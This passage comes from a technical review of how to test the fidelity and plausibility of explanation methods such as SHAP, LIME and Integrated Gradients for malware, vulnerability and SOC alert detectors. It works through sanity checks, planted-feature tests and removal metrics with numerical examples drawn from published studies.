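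Alquliti and colleagues take the higher scores to mean better explanations. Since the explainer was SHAP every time, a precision of 0.09 could mean that the forest relies on features outside the lists, in which case SHAP was right to rank those features highly. It could also mean that SHAP described the forest inaccurately. But they present their scores as a measure of relevance to analysts, which earlier metrics such as fidelity leave out, and the comparison is legitimate for that purpose.

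The lists themselves were a bigger problem, because the list was empty for two types of attack, bots and infiltration, so every explanation of those attacks scored zero however good it was. If the averages include those zeros, as the formula implies, they understate the agreement for all three detectors. Alquliti and colleagues suggest revising the lists with feedback from users. A SOC that did this would have to hide the explanations from its experts during the revision, or the experts might add whatever the explainer had highlighted. Even a complete list may be too narrow, since two analysts can justify the same verdict with different evidence. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* argues against relying on a single reference explanation.

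Cheng and colleagues measured fidelity and agreement separately for ten explainers and seven detectors of vulnerable source code. Their fidelity score is the drop in the predicted probability of a vulnerability after removing or masking the explainer's top-ranked features. Their agreement score, line coverage, is the share of the relevant code that those features include. They computed it once for the lines that trigger the vulnerability and once for the lines the repair changes.

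On a standard test collection, GNNExplainer, a method for networks that process graphs, had a fidelity of 74% to 92% on the detector IVDetect. Its coverage of the triggering lines ranged from 7% to 64%. Part of that range probably comes from the number of statements shown, from one to seven, because one statement can't cover much. Cheng and colleagues allowed for this by also computing the score of a random choice and the highest possible score. For LIME on the detector SySeVR, with seven tokens shown:

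| Score | LIME | Random choice | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (drop in probability) | 0.86 | 0.13 | – |
| Coverage of the repaired lines | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.86 |

The tokens LIME identified mattered a great deal to the detector but were hardly more likely than random ones to be in the repaired lines. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for assessing explainers of vulnerability detectors, but another of their experiments suggests that the mismatch comes from the detectors. They made up to a hundred small random changes to each vulnerable sample and examined those that flipped the detector's verdict to safe. Depending on the detector, 43% to 90% of those changes touched neither the triggering lines nor the repaired ones. An explainer that highlighted only vulnerable lines would have misdescribed such a detector.

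Cheng and colleagues also retrained a detector called Reveal on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions that differed mainly in the repaired lines. After retraining, the explainer GradCAM's coverage of those lines rose from 40% to 68% with seven statements shown. The explainer was the same, so the change must have come from the detector. Coverage therefore depends on both the detector and the explainer. It is useful to a programmer who wants to find the bug, but when coverage is low, it doesn't show which of the two is at fault. Fidelity fell from 0.45 to 0.21 over the same retraining, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously establish how accurately the explainers describe the models.

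Coverage is also reliable only if the labels are correct. Cheng and colleagues cite research that found labelling errors of 20% to 71% in real-world vulnerability data, so an explainer can score lower because its output doesn't match an incorrect label.

### Why plausibility still matters

An analyst can't act on "feature 4113: 0.31", even if the number is correct. *Unifying VXAI* lists plausibility as a goal of explanations because people more easily accept and interpret an explanation that fits what they know. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) goes further and argues for replacing strict correspondence to the algorithm with plausibility in the user's own context, because users in its research never asked how the algorithm worked.

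Experts interviewed for that work were more cautious. One warned that in critical medical applications a false explanation may do more harm. Another distinguished false statements from correct information that did not affect the classification. In a SOC, for example, a note that attackers often register new domains may help an analyst even if the detector did not use the domain, as long as the screen presents it as background and not as the reason for the alert.

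Choosing an explainer by its plausibility ratings alone is risky. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) equates plausibility with persuasiveness, the power to convince someone of a prediction whether or not it is correct. If so, the explainer with the best ratings might also be the most likely to make analysts accept wrong verdicts.

Implausible explanations can be valuable if they are faithful. They led Warnecke and colleagues to the artefacts in their detectors, and Cheng and colleagues found another by accident. Before the detector DeepWuKong reads a program, software replaces the variable names with VAR1, VAR2 and so on. A fault in that step had numbered the same variables differently in vulnerable and repaired code. When Cheng and colleagues changed the numbering by hand, DeepWuKong misclassified both versions. A programmer would rate an explanation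 that highlighted "VAR2" very low, but it would have led researchers directly to the fault.

### Fidelity before plausibility

An odd explanation is much stronger evidence of a faulty detector once the explainer has passed a fidelity test. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs of detector and explainer, 20% of the detectors rely on an artefact and, independently, 30% of the explainers misdescribe their detector. For simplicity, suppose also that these explainers make a sound detector look odd and a faulty one look sensible.

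| Combination | How the explanation looks | Before the fidelity test | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty detector, working explainer | Odd | 140 | 140 |
| Sound detector, failing explainer | Odd | 240 | 24 |
| Sound detector, working explainer | Sensible | 560 | 560 |
| Faulty detector, failing explainer | Sensible | 60 | 6 |

The last column shows the results after a test that rejects 90% of the failing explainers and none of the working ones. Before the test, 140 of the 380 odd-looking explanations (37%) come from a faulty detector. After it, 140 of 164 do (85%). The number of faulty detectors with a sensible-looking explanation falls from 60 to 6. The percentages are invented, and a real fidelity test will pass some failing explainers and reject some working ones, but any test that removes mostly failing explainers will shift the figures in the same direction.

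A SOC should therefore test fidelity first, on its own detector and alert types, and reject any explainer that fails, even if analysts like it. Because fidelity is a matter of degree, the SOC has to set the pass mark before anyone sees the analysts' ratings. Experts can then review explanations from the methods that pass. If they find an explanation odd, the detector's designers should check whether the feature it points to is an artefact of the training data. If the feature is legitimate but analysts can't make sense of it, the designers can rename it or group it with related features, then repeat the fidelity test on the new version.

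## Testing explanations on scrambled models and planted answers

A SOC can reject the worst explainers before measuring fidelity in detail by testing them on cases where it already knows the right result. In one test, it scrambles the detector to destroy what the detector learned about attacks, then checks that the explanation changes. In another, it trains a detector to depend on a chosen feature, then checks that the explanation names that feature.

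### Scrambling the detector

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture. An edge detector uses no classifier and no training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken an outline of the object for an explanation of how the network recognised it.

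They proposed two tests that an edge detector would fail. The first randomises the model's weights:

1. Explain an input with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights with random numbers and keep the architecture. The tester can do this to one layer at a time, or start at the output layer and work down until the whole network is random.
3. Explain the same input again.
4. Compute how similar the two explanations are.

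For the worked alert, suppose that random weights turn the detector into

$$h = 0.05 - 0.30M + 0.20D + 0.10N - 0.05S$$

The Shapley value of M has changed from 0.175 to −0.30, D from 0.175 to 0.20, N from 0 to 0.10, and S from 0.50 to −0.05. The rank correlation between the old and new values is −0.32. A text generator that always names the script and the new domain as the cause would give the same ranking both times, a correlation of 1, because its output doesn't depend on the detector.

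In the second test, researchers shuffle the training labels and train the same architecture on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained the network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled examples right. It could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers compare shuffling the labels to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanations are the same as for a model trained on the real diagnoses, the explanations don't show how scans relate to diagnoses.

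They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, once with signed attributions and once with absolute values, and with two measures from image processing, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. The plain gradient passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network was random. They judged that GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, also passed, although its SSIM on the largest network was about as high as Guided Backpropagation's.

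Integrated Gradients passed or failed depending on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after several of the network's 17 blocks had been randomized, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method multiplies a gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, so the input remains visible in the explanation even when the gradient is noise.

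Security data make this much worse, because a malware detector may have a thousand yes/no features, of which a file has only twenty. With an all-zero baseline, the 980 absent features score zero for any detector, trained or random. Suppose the twenty present features get unrelated scores for two different detectors, with half the scores negative. The rank correlation of absolute values over all 1,000 features is 0.9999. The signed correlation averages zero, and so does the correlation of absolute values over the twenty present features alone. A SOC that took absolute values over every feature would therefore wrongly reject explainers.

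### How good explainers fail and useless ones pass

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) attributes some of the failures to the task. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may do the same, because even random layers respond more to strokes than to blank paper. The maps then look alike even though the explainer is working.

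They treat this as confounding: the task determines both what the network learns and which images the tester uses. Their correction compares the maps across several tasks. Write $E(x, f_t)$ for the explanation of input $x$ by a network trained on task $t$, and $f_0$ for the random network:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \bigl[E(x, f_t) - E(x, f_0)\bigr]\Pr(t \mid x)$$

An explainer is insensitive to the model only if this effect is zero. Yona and Greenfeld added a second task, in which half the images were missing the bottom of the digit and the network had to identify them. Guided Backpropagation's maps for the trained and random networks were nearly the same on ordinary digit recognition but clearly different on the new task.

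Guided Backpropagation does depend on the model in some settings, which the 2018 results had seemed to rule out. This partly defends the method, but on tasks that resemble the first one, the map would look the same if the network had learned nothing, so the test has to run on the detector that the SOC will use.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, have a more damaging objection, which concerns the similarity measure. For patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps, SSIM multiplies a factor that compares their means by a factor that compares their patterns. The pattern factor is

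$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If the explainer outputs pure noise, the covariance averages zero. With variances of 0.05 and $c = 0.0009$, the pattern factor is then about 0.009, close to a perfect score in a test where low similarity counts as good. Rank correlation has the same weakness. A random number generator passes, and an explainer that is partly noise gets a better score than a cleaner one.

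Their other objection is that randomising only the upper layers leaves part of the original network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the upper layers can't either, whatever their weights, so a faithful explainer should give the patch no relevance before or after randomisation. Neurons that fire strongly in the lower layers also tend to keep dominating the output. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if the strong neurons are five times as active as an equal number of weak ones, the weak ones contribute more to the output at most about 6% of the time. Some architectures also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past it, so randomising that layer leaves much of the signal unchanged. In ResNet-34, which has them, the class scores before and after randomisation were still clearly correlated.

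These effects help explain a contradiction that Binder and colleagues found across 1,000 photographs and three networks. Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient methods under weight randomisation, but better in a removal test, which blurred the regions each method ranked highest. The researchers conclude that weight randomisation can show whether an explanation responds to the model, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that do. This seems right, because a correlation of 0.05 is no better than one of 0.15 if noise could account for the difference.

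### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One, the smooth version, averages each explanation over 50 slightly altered copies of the input before comparing, which removes some noise. Gradient methods then did worse, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts. But the widest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

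Their efficient version drops the comparison of two maps. It randomises the whole network and asks whether the explanation has become more disorderly. The tester sorts the attributions into bins, computes the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ from the share $p_i$ in each bin, and takes the relative rise:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the explanation of the trained network and $\hat e$ that of the random one. Say that 100 attributions fall 90 in one bin and 10 in another before randomisation, and 50, 25 and 25 afterwards. Entropy goes from 0.325 to 1.040, a rise of 220%. A random number generator scores about zero, because its output is equally disorderly both times, so noise no longer wins.

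Hedström and colleagues tested ten attribution methods this way. None reached the entropy of random attributions, and no method was best across all the networks and data sets. They infer that all ten underperform in absolute terms, but that conclusion is too harsh for sparse inputs. In the malware example, the 980 zeros stay in one bin, so even an exact explainer couldn't exceed an entropy of 0.16, while 100 evenly filled bins would give 4.6. Leaving out the absent features again fixes the problem.

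Researchers have since applied these tests outside the original setting. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) used the efficient version on classifiers of remote-sensing images, along with a check that compares the explanation for the correct class with the explanation for another class. The second check is of little use for a detector with two classes, because the benign score is one minus the malicious score and the two explanations are therefore opposites whatever the detector learned.

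*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied weight randomisation to an explainer for the distance a network assigns between two items, here pictures of a bee and a fly. When layers were randomised cumulatively, from the top or from the bottom, the correlation with the original explanation never exceeded 0.30. When they were randomised one at a time, the correlation for the fourth layer was 0.92. The explainer may be at fault, or the fourth layer may hardly affect the distance. To find out which, the tester has to check how much randomising that layer changed the model's own output.

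*Unifying VXAI* notes that the scrambling test works for any type of explanation with a suitable similarity measure, and lists example-based explanations, counterfactuals and text as candidates. The test is uninformative when a language model explains its own verdict, because a model with random weights writes gibberish and the explanation will always change. Testers plant hints in the prompt instead. But if a language model writes explanations for a separate detector, the SOC can scramble the detector and leave the language model unchanged. If the explanation then stayed the same, that would prove it does not depend on what the detector learned.

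*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) compares explanations of models trained on ordinary tables of data, but it lacks a scrambled control. Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models to predict the quality of wine from eleven chemical measurements and kept the 27 whose error was within 15% of the best. LIME ranked the same feature first for essentially every model and wine. SHAP's top features differed in 12% of comparisons between two models, but in two thirds of those cases the models' sensitivities showed no matching difference. Spieker and colleagues at one point interpret LIME's agreement as a sign that the feature dominates, but later leave open whether LIME makes different models look alike. Training a few models on shuffled quality scores would help to settle this. If LIME still ranked that feature first every time, its agreement on the 27 good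 models would be very weak evidence that the feature dominates.

### Planting an answer

An explanation can change when the model is scrambled and still misdescribe the original model. A planted answer is a harder test because the explanation has to match it.

In the simplest version, which Nauta and colleagues call the white box check, the tester trains a model that people can read, runs the explainer as if the model were opaque, and compares the explanation with the model's known formula. The worked alert is a check of this kind, and an explainer that gave N a large score would fail it. But the SOC's real detector is usually far more complicated than any formula that people can read.

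Planting a feature in the training data allows explanations to be tested on a model more like the real detector. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits. They trained two networks on the same images, one to identify the added shape and the other to identify the digit, each to 99% accuracy. A correct explanation therefore had to highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. The researchers judged example maps by eye and found that Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both did this.

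They also joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label each pair by the object from one group of five classes. Both explainers highlighted the espresso but not the baboon for this network, and highlighted both for networks without this training. High accuracy would be good evidence that the network had learned to ignore the baboon, but it was right on only about 77% of pairs, so it may have used the wrong photograph fairly often.

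The tester should therefore confirm by intervention that the model uses the planted feature. In a SOC, the tester could add a harmless yes/no tag to the training alerts, present on most malicious ones and absent from most benign ones, and train a copy of the detector on them. The tester would then switch the tag on or off in alerts the copy has never seen, changing nothing else, and record the score. If the score barely changes, the planting failed and the alert can't count against the explainer.

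When the switch does change the verdict, the explainer should rank the tag near the top. If each alert has twenty features, a random ranking would put the tag in the top five in about 50 of 200 alerts, so finding it there in 60 would not show that the explainer works.

The tester also needs a second copy of the detector, trained with the tag assigned by coin toss. If the explainer highlights the tag for this copy too, it is probably responding to something in the data, perhaps the tag's rarity.

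### Why a planted success may not carry over

Planted features are usually strong, simple and separate from everything else. Real evidence of an attack overlaps. Suppose a detector has a planted tag P and treats the script and the new domain as interchangeable, so that either is enough:

$$q = 0.05 + 0.50P + 0.40\max(M, D)$$

An alert with all three features gets a score of 0.95. An explainer that removes one feature at a time and reports the drop in the score gives 0.50 to P, so it detects the planted feature. It gives zero to M (the script) and D (the domain), because when one is missing the other still adds the full 0.40. An analyst would conclude that the script and the domain played no part. Shapley values also give P 0.50, but they give M and D 0.20 each. Both explainers pass the planted test, although the first is badly wrong about the natural features.

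The tester also knows that the tag is the artefact, so counting how often it reaches the top five takes no judgement. An analyst doesn't have that information and may overlook "feature 4113" even when the explainer correctly ranks it first. The snow behind the wolves in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment was easier to spot than most artefacts in security data, because anyone can recognise snow.

Planting several features of different kinds reduces the problem. A SOC could plant one strong tag, one weak tag, and a pair that matters only in combination, as M and D do in the original detector. If an explainer finds the strong tag but misses the pair, the SOC knows that the explainer can miss combinations and can decide whether its detector is likely to rely on them.

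### Control tests in security

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, ran what they call a sanity check on explainers for Android malware. They first applied five explainers to one app that a classifier had labelled malicious. The permission to read text messages counted towards the malicious verdict according to LIME (0.011) and LEMNA, a variant of LIME built for security (0.255), but against it according to SHAP (−0.085). The other two explainers, Anchor and LORE, produce if-then rules, and their rules for this app had no condition in common.

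Fan and colleagues scored the five explainers for stability, robustness and effectiveness on five malware collections, the largest with 9,133 samples. Despite its name, their check does not scramble anything. One collection came with a manual analysis of three samples from each of its 71 families. They treat this analysis as ground truth for explanations, although it covers what the malware does and not what the classifier used.

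They considered the 2018 randomisation tests but set them aside, arguing that such work dealt mainly with explainers for image networks and needed gradients, while most malware classifiers are of other types. That objection applies to some of the explainers that Adebayo and colleagues examined, but the tests themselves require only two models and an explanation from each. A random forest has no weights to randomise in the usual sense, but a tester can train it on shuffled labels and run SHAP or LIME on the result.

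Planted tests could also have narrowed the dispute over text messages. If Fan and colleagues had trained a classifier in which the text-message permission was known to raise the malicious score, an explainer that gave it a negative sign would have been wrong, at least for that classifier.

### Which controls to run on an alert classifier

The tester first fixes the explainer's settings, including the baseline, and uses the same alerts throughout. All comparisons use signed attributions over the features present in each alert.

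| Control | What to do | Result that disqualifies the explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Explain each alert twice with the real detector, the second time after switching a feature that the detector ignores | The two explanations are nearly unrelated |
| Random weights | Randomise the whole detector, several times over | Similarity to the original explanations is about as high as in the repeat |
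| Shuffled labels | Retrain on shuffled labels until the detector has memorised them | The same |
| Planted tag | Train with the tag, and keep the alerts where switching it changes the verdict | The tag misses the top five more often than a limit set in advance, such as 5% |
| Random tag | Train with the tag assigned by coin toss, and confirm that switching it does nothing | The tag keeps appearing in the top five |

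The repeat test comes first because it shows how noisy the explainer is. An explainer with a correlation of 0.90 between repeats and 0.85 after scrambling is rejected. One with correlations of 0.90 and 0.05 goes on to the planted-tag test. One with 0.10 and 0.05 might look excellent on the second figure alone, but its output is mostly noise.

Testing with shuffled labels requires an extra precaution in security because attacks are rare. If 1% of the training alerts are malicious, a detector that calls everything benign is 99% accurate on shuffled labels without having memorised anything. The tester should balance the two classes or check that the detector also reproduces the shuffled malicious labels. When testing with random weights, the tester should compare the scrambled detector's scores with the original's. If the scores are still correlated, an unchanged explanation may be correct,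 and the tester has to scramble the weights more thoroughly before rejecting it.

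## Measuring fidelity by removing features

An explainer that passes the control tests responds to the detector, but it may still rank the features of ordinary alerts in the wrong order. Testers usually check the ranking with a removal test, in which they remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and record how far the detector's score falls. If those features produced the score, it should fall quickly.

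### The removal test step by step

1. Record the detector's score for an alert.
2. Rank the alert's features by attribution, highest first.
3. Replace the top feature with a neutral value, such as zero, and score the alert again.
4. Do the same with the top two features, then the top three, and so on.
5. Plot the score against the number of features removed, and average the curves over many alerts.
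6. Take the area under the curve. If every step removes one feature, the mean of the scores will do. A lower figure means higher fidelity.
7. Repeat the test several times with the features in random order, and compare.

Warnecke and colleagues call the score after removal the descriptive accuracy. Write $T_k$ for the explanation's top $k$ features, $x \setminus T_k$ for the input without them, and $f$ for the score of the class that the detector originally chose:

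$$DA_k = f(x \setminus T_k)$$

If the detector called an event benign, $f$ is the benign score, so a fall always means that the removed features supported the verdict.

With zeros as the replacement value, the worked alert's scores for explanation A (M, D, N, S) and explanation B (S, M, D, N) are:

| Features removed | A | B | Average over all random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
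| 1 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean after removal | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

B's mean is the lowest that any order can reach. A does worse than chance, and only four of the 24 possible orders are worse. Without the random column, a tester might have thought A's 0.45 was mediocre, since it is half the original score. The alarm threshold is 0.50. Removing B's top feature alone stops the alarm, but removing A's top two features does not.

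### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, use two measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the tester removes the top features. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only those features:

$$\text{comp}_k = f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{suff}_k = f(x) - f(T_k)$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. For the top two features of the worked alert:

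| | A (M and D) | B (S and M) |
|---|---|---|
| Score without them | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Score with only them | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.25 |

B scores better on both measures, but the measures can disagree when features duplicate each other. In the detector with the planted tag P, either the script (M) or the new domain (D) was enough to add 0.40, and an alert with all three features scored 0.95. If an explanation names P and M, its sufficiency is a perfect 0, because those two features alone still give 0.95. Removing them leaves 0.45, because D adds the same 0.40 that M did. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.50, but it would have been 0.90 if the explanation had also named D. An analyst who only wants enough evidence to justify the verdict doesn't need D, but D matters to an analyst who wants to know what would stop the alert.

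Both measures depend on $k$. DeYoung and colleagues either set $k$ to the average length of the passages people had highlighted, or averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. A SOC could set $k$ to the number of features its analysts see on screen.

DeYoung and colleagues' 2019 results, on text rather than security data, show how much the comparison with random order matters. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.437, against 0.081 for words in random order. On articles about medical trials, it was 0.006, against −0.001 for random order. The second model was poor at its task, and the researchers observed that poor models tend to show only marginal differences between explainers and random order.

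They also tested attention, the weights a network uses to combine the words of a text. On the medical articles, attention matched the passages people had marked far better than LIME (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). But removing the words with the most attention left the model's confidence almost unchanged (a comprehensiveness of −0.002).

### Using the size of the attributions

The measures so far use only the order of the features. An explainer could give S a score of 0.50 or 0.18, and as long as S came first, the curve would be the same. Faithfulness correlation, which Kalakoti and colleagues applied to SOC alerts, uses the sizes too. The tester removes many random sets of features $T$ and correlates the total attribution of each set with the fall in the score:

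$$FC = \operatorname{corr}_T\Bigl(\sum_{i \in T} r_i,\; f(x) - f(x \setminus T)\Bigr)$$

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the fall that the attributions predict and the fall that occurs. Write $I$ for the amount by which the tester changes each feature:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_i I_i r_i - \bigl(f(x) - f(x - I)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

When the tester removes yes/no features by changing them from 1 to 0, $I_i$ is 1 for each removed feature and 0 for the rest, so the first term is again the sum of the removed features' attributions.

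To apply these measures to the worked alert, both explanations need numbers. Let B have the Shapley values, 0.50 for S, 0.175 each for M and D, and 0 for N. Give A the scores 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 in its own order, which also sum to 0.85. There are six pairs of features to remove:

| Pair removed | Actual fall | Fall predicted by A | Fall predicted by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, D | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
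| M, N | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.175 |
| M, S | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| D, N | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.175 |
| D, S | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.675 |
| N, S | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The faithfulness correlation is −0.32 for A and 0.99 for B. Infidelity is 0.097 for A and 0.004 for B. B isn't perfect on either measure because it gives M and D fixed scores, even though each is worth more when the other is present.

Infidelity is sensitive to scale. Doubling all of B's attributions would leave the correlation at 0.99 but raise infidelity to 0.185, which is worse than A's. Testers should therefore use infidelity only to compare explainers whose attributions are supposed to add up to a change in the score.

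### Deduction, augmentation and synthetic tests

A SOC acts on verdicts, and a large fall in the score may leave the verdict as it was. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, measured verdicts directly. Their explainer, LEMNA, fits a mixture of several linear formulas where LIME fits one, with a penalty that pushes neighbouring features, such as adjacent bytes of a program, towards equal weights. They devised three tests for the features that an explainer selects:

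- **Deduction.** Set the selected features to zero. The verdict should change.
- **Augmentation.** Copy their values into a random input that has the opposite verdict. That input should now get the original verdict.
- **Synthetic.** Keep their values and give every other feature a random value. The verdict should stay the same.

The result of each test is a positive classification rate, the share of altered inputs that get the original verdict. ("Positive" here doesn't mean malicious.) The table applies the tests to the top two features of the worked alert, with a coin toss for each random value:

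| Test | Desired rate | A | B | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Low | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Augmentation | High | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Synthetic | High | 50% | 100% | 75% |

A fails the augmentation test every time. S alone is enough for an alarm, so any event that the detector calls benign lacks S, and adding M and D to such an event brings its score only to 0.40. In the synthetic test A scores 50%, lower than the 75% that two features picked at random would score.

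A tester should look at the scores as well as count changed verdicts, because the count doesn't show how far a score moved. With a cutoff of 0.5, a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 isn't counted, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 is.

Guo and colleagues applied the tests to two kinds of detector. One used recurrent networks, which process sequences, to find where functions begin in machine code. The other classified PDF files as malicious or benign from 135 yes/no features. When they zeroed the five bytes, out of 200, that LEMNA ranked highest, at most 25% of the function-start verdicts stayed the same. Copying five features from one PDF file into a file of the opposite class gave the second file the first file's verdict in 75% of cases. LEMNA beat LIME and random selection in all three tests, and on PDF files LIME did no better than random selection.

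They also compared the output of each explainer's fitted formula with the detector's output. On PDF files the typical error was 0.026 for LEMNA and 0.118 for LIME. This is weaker evidence than the three tests because they measured the error only at the input being explained. A formula that returned 0.90 regardless of the features would have no error on the worked alert, even though it would not show which features led to the score.

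### Six explainers on four security detectors

Warnecke and colleagues ran the removal test on a wider range of explainers in 2019. They tested LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, which need only the detector's outputs, and three methods that need access to its weights: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the network's output backwards layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons so that every layer has the same total relevance.

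They rebuilt four detectors from published work:

| Detector | Task | Input | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | Thousands of features, such as permissions and network addresses | 129,013 apps | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF files | 135 yes/no features | 10,000 files | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Android malware | The app's bytecode, up to about 520,000 instructions | 2,123 apps | 94.9% |
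| VulDeePecker | Vulnerable C and C++ code | Snippets of 50 tokens | 39,757 snippets | 90.8% |

They first checked whether the choice of explainer mattered. For each pair of explainers, they computed the proportion of top-ranked features the two shared, using the top 10 features, or the top 50 for DAMD's long inputs. The top features differed considerably, and on VulDeePecker every explainer produced a different top 10.

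The removal test set features to zero in Drebin+ and Mimicus+, replaced instructions in DAMD with ones that do nothing, and replaced tokens in VulDeePecker with vectors of zeros. The table gives the area under the descriptive accuracy curve, where lower is better. The last column gives the paper's measure of sparsity, where higher is better.

| Explainer | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Average area | Average sparsity |
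|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 | 0.886 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 | 0.873 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.772 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 | 0.867 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 | 0.612 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.757 |

Integrated Gradients had the best average, with LRP close behind, but the ranking varied by detector. On VulDeePecker, LIME did slightly better than Integrated Gradients. Plain gradients were as good as LRP on Drebin+ and Mimicus+ but very poor on the other two detectors. On DAMD, only Integrated Gradients and LRP found instructions whose removal substantially changed the score. A SOC that tested plain gradients on the PDF detector and then used them on DAMD would have got explanations that missed most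 of what produced the score.

Warnecke and colleagues did not report results for removing features in random order, so the table doesn't show whether SHAP's 0.891 on Drebin+ was better than chance. Some of SHAP's explanations were also all zeros, which made the order of removal arbitrary in those cases. Different replacement values might also change the ranking.

Sparsity measures how much of the explanation an analyst can ignore. Warnecke and colleagues scaled the attributions to lie between −1 and 1 and computed the share within a distance $r$ of zero, which they call the mass around zero:

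$$MAZ(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(z)\,dz$$

where $h$ is the normalised histogram of the scaled attributions. The area under this curve equals one minus the average size of the scaled attributions. B's Shapley values, divided by the largest, are 1, 0.35, 0.35 and 0, so the area is 0.575. An explanation that gave all its relevance to N, the feature the detector ignores, would get 0.75, the highest possible with four features. Sparsity is therefore worth comparing only among explainers that have done well in the removal test.

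Explanation methods differ greatly on long inputs. For one malicious app, LRP gave 14 instructions a scaled relevance above 0.2, few enough for an analyst to check, while LEMNA gave 2,048.

Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP, or LIME when only the vendor can see the detector's weights. They also tried copying such a detector by training new networks on its predictions, then applied LRP to the copies. The top 10 features matched those from the original network about 70% of the time on Drebin+ and 55% on Mimicus+. This could help a SOC that buys its detector, but the copy might rely on different features. The SOC should therefore rank the features using the copy and run the removal test on the vendor's detector, since the test needs only the detector's scores.

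The 2018 and 2019 results contradict each other on PDF malware. Guo and colleagues found LEMNA far ahead of LIME, which did no better than chance, while Warnecke and colleagues found LIME ahead, scoring 0.257 to LEMNA's 0.405 (lower is better). Both teams used detectors with the same 135 features and gave each explainer 500 altered copies of the input. However, Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA with fewer linear formulas, and they measured the detector's scores instead of its verdicts. Neither team tested which difference mattered, so a SOC has a strong reason to test the exact software it plans to run.

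### Artefacts in the detectors

In the explanations for Mimicus+, the number of JavaScript elements was among the strongest signs of malware. This makes sense because 88% of the malicious files contained JavaScript, compared with only about 6% of the benign ones, although an attacker could try to evade the detector by hiding the script. Other influential features, such as the number of page boxes in the US letter format, had no evident connection with security. One feature related to page positions ranked among the top features for malware even though it was present in every file, so its presence could not distinguish malicious files from benign ones.

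Drebin+ treated a touchscreen requirement, a launcher entry and internet permission together as evidence that an app was benign, although all three are also common in malware. Its evidence for malware was much more sensible and included the permission to send text messages, which some malware uses to run up charges at premium numbers. VulDeePecker gave weight to semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which suggests that it had memorised quirks of its training data.

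For DAMD, Warnecke and colleagues give examples of legitimate evidence. In the malware family GoldDream, the highlighted instructions belonged to the code that intercepts text messages and calls. Integrated Gradients and LRP had high fidelity on this detector, which makes it more likely that DAMD used those instructions.

### A detector that explains itself

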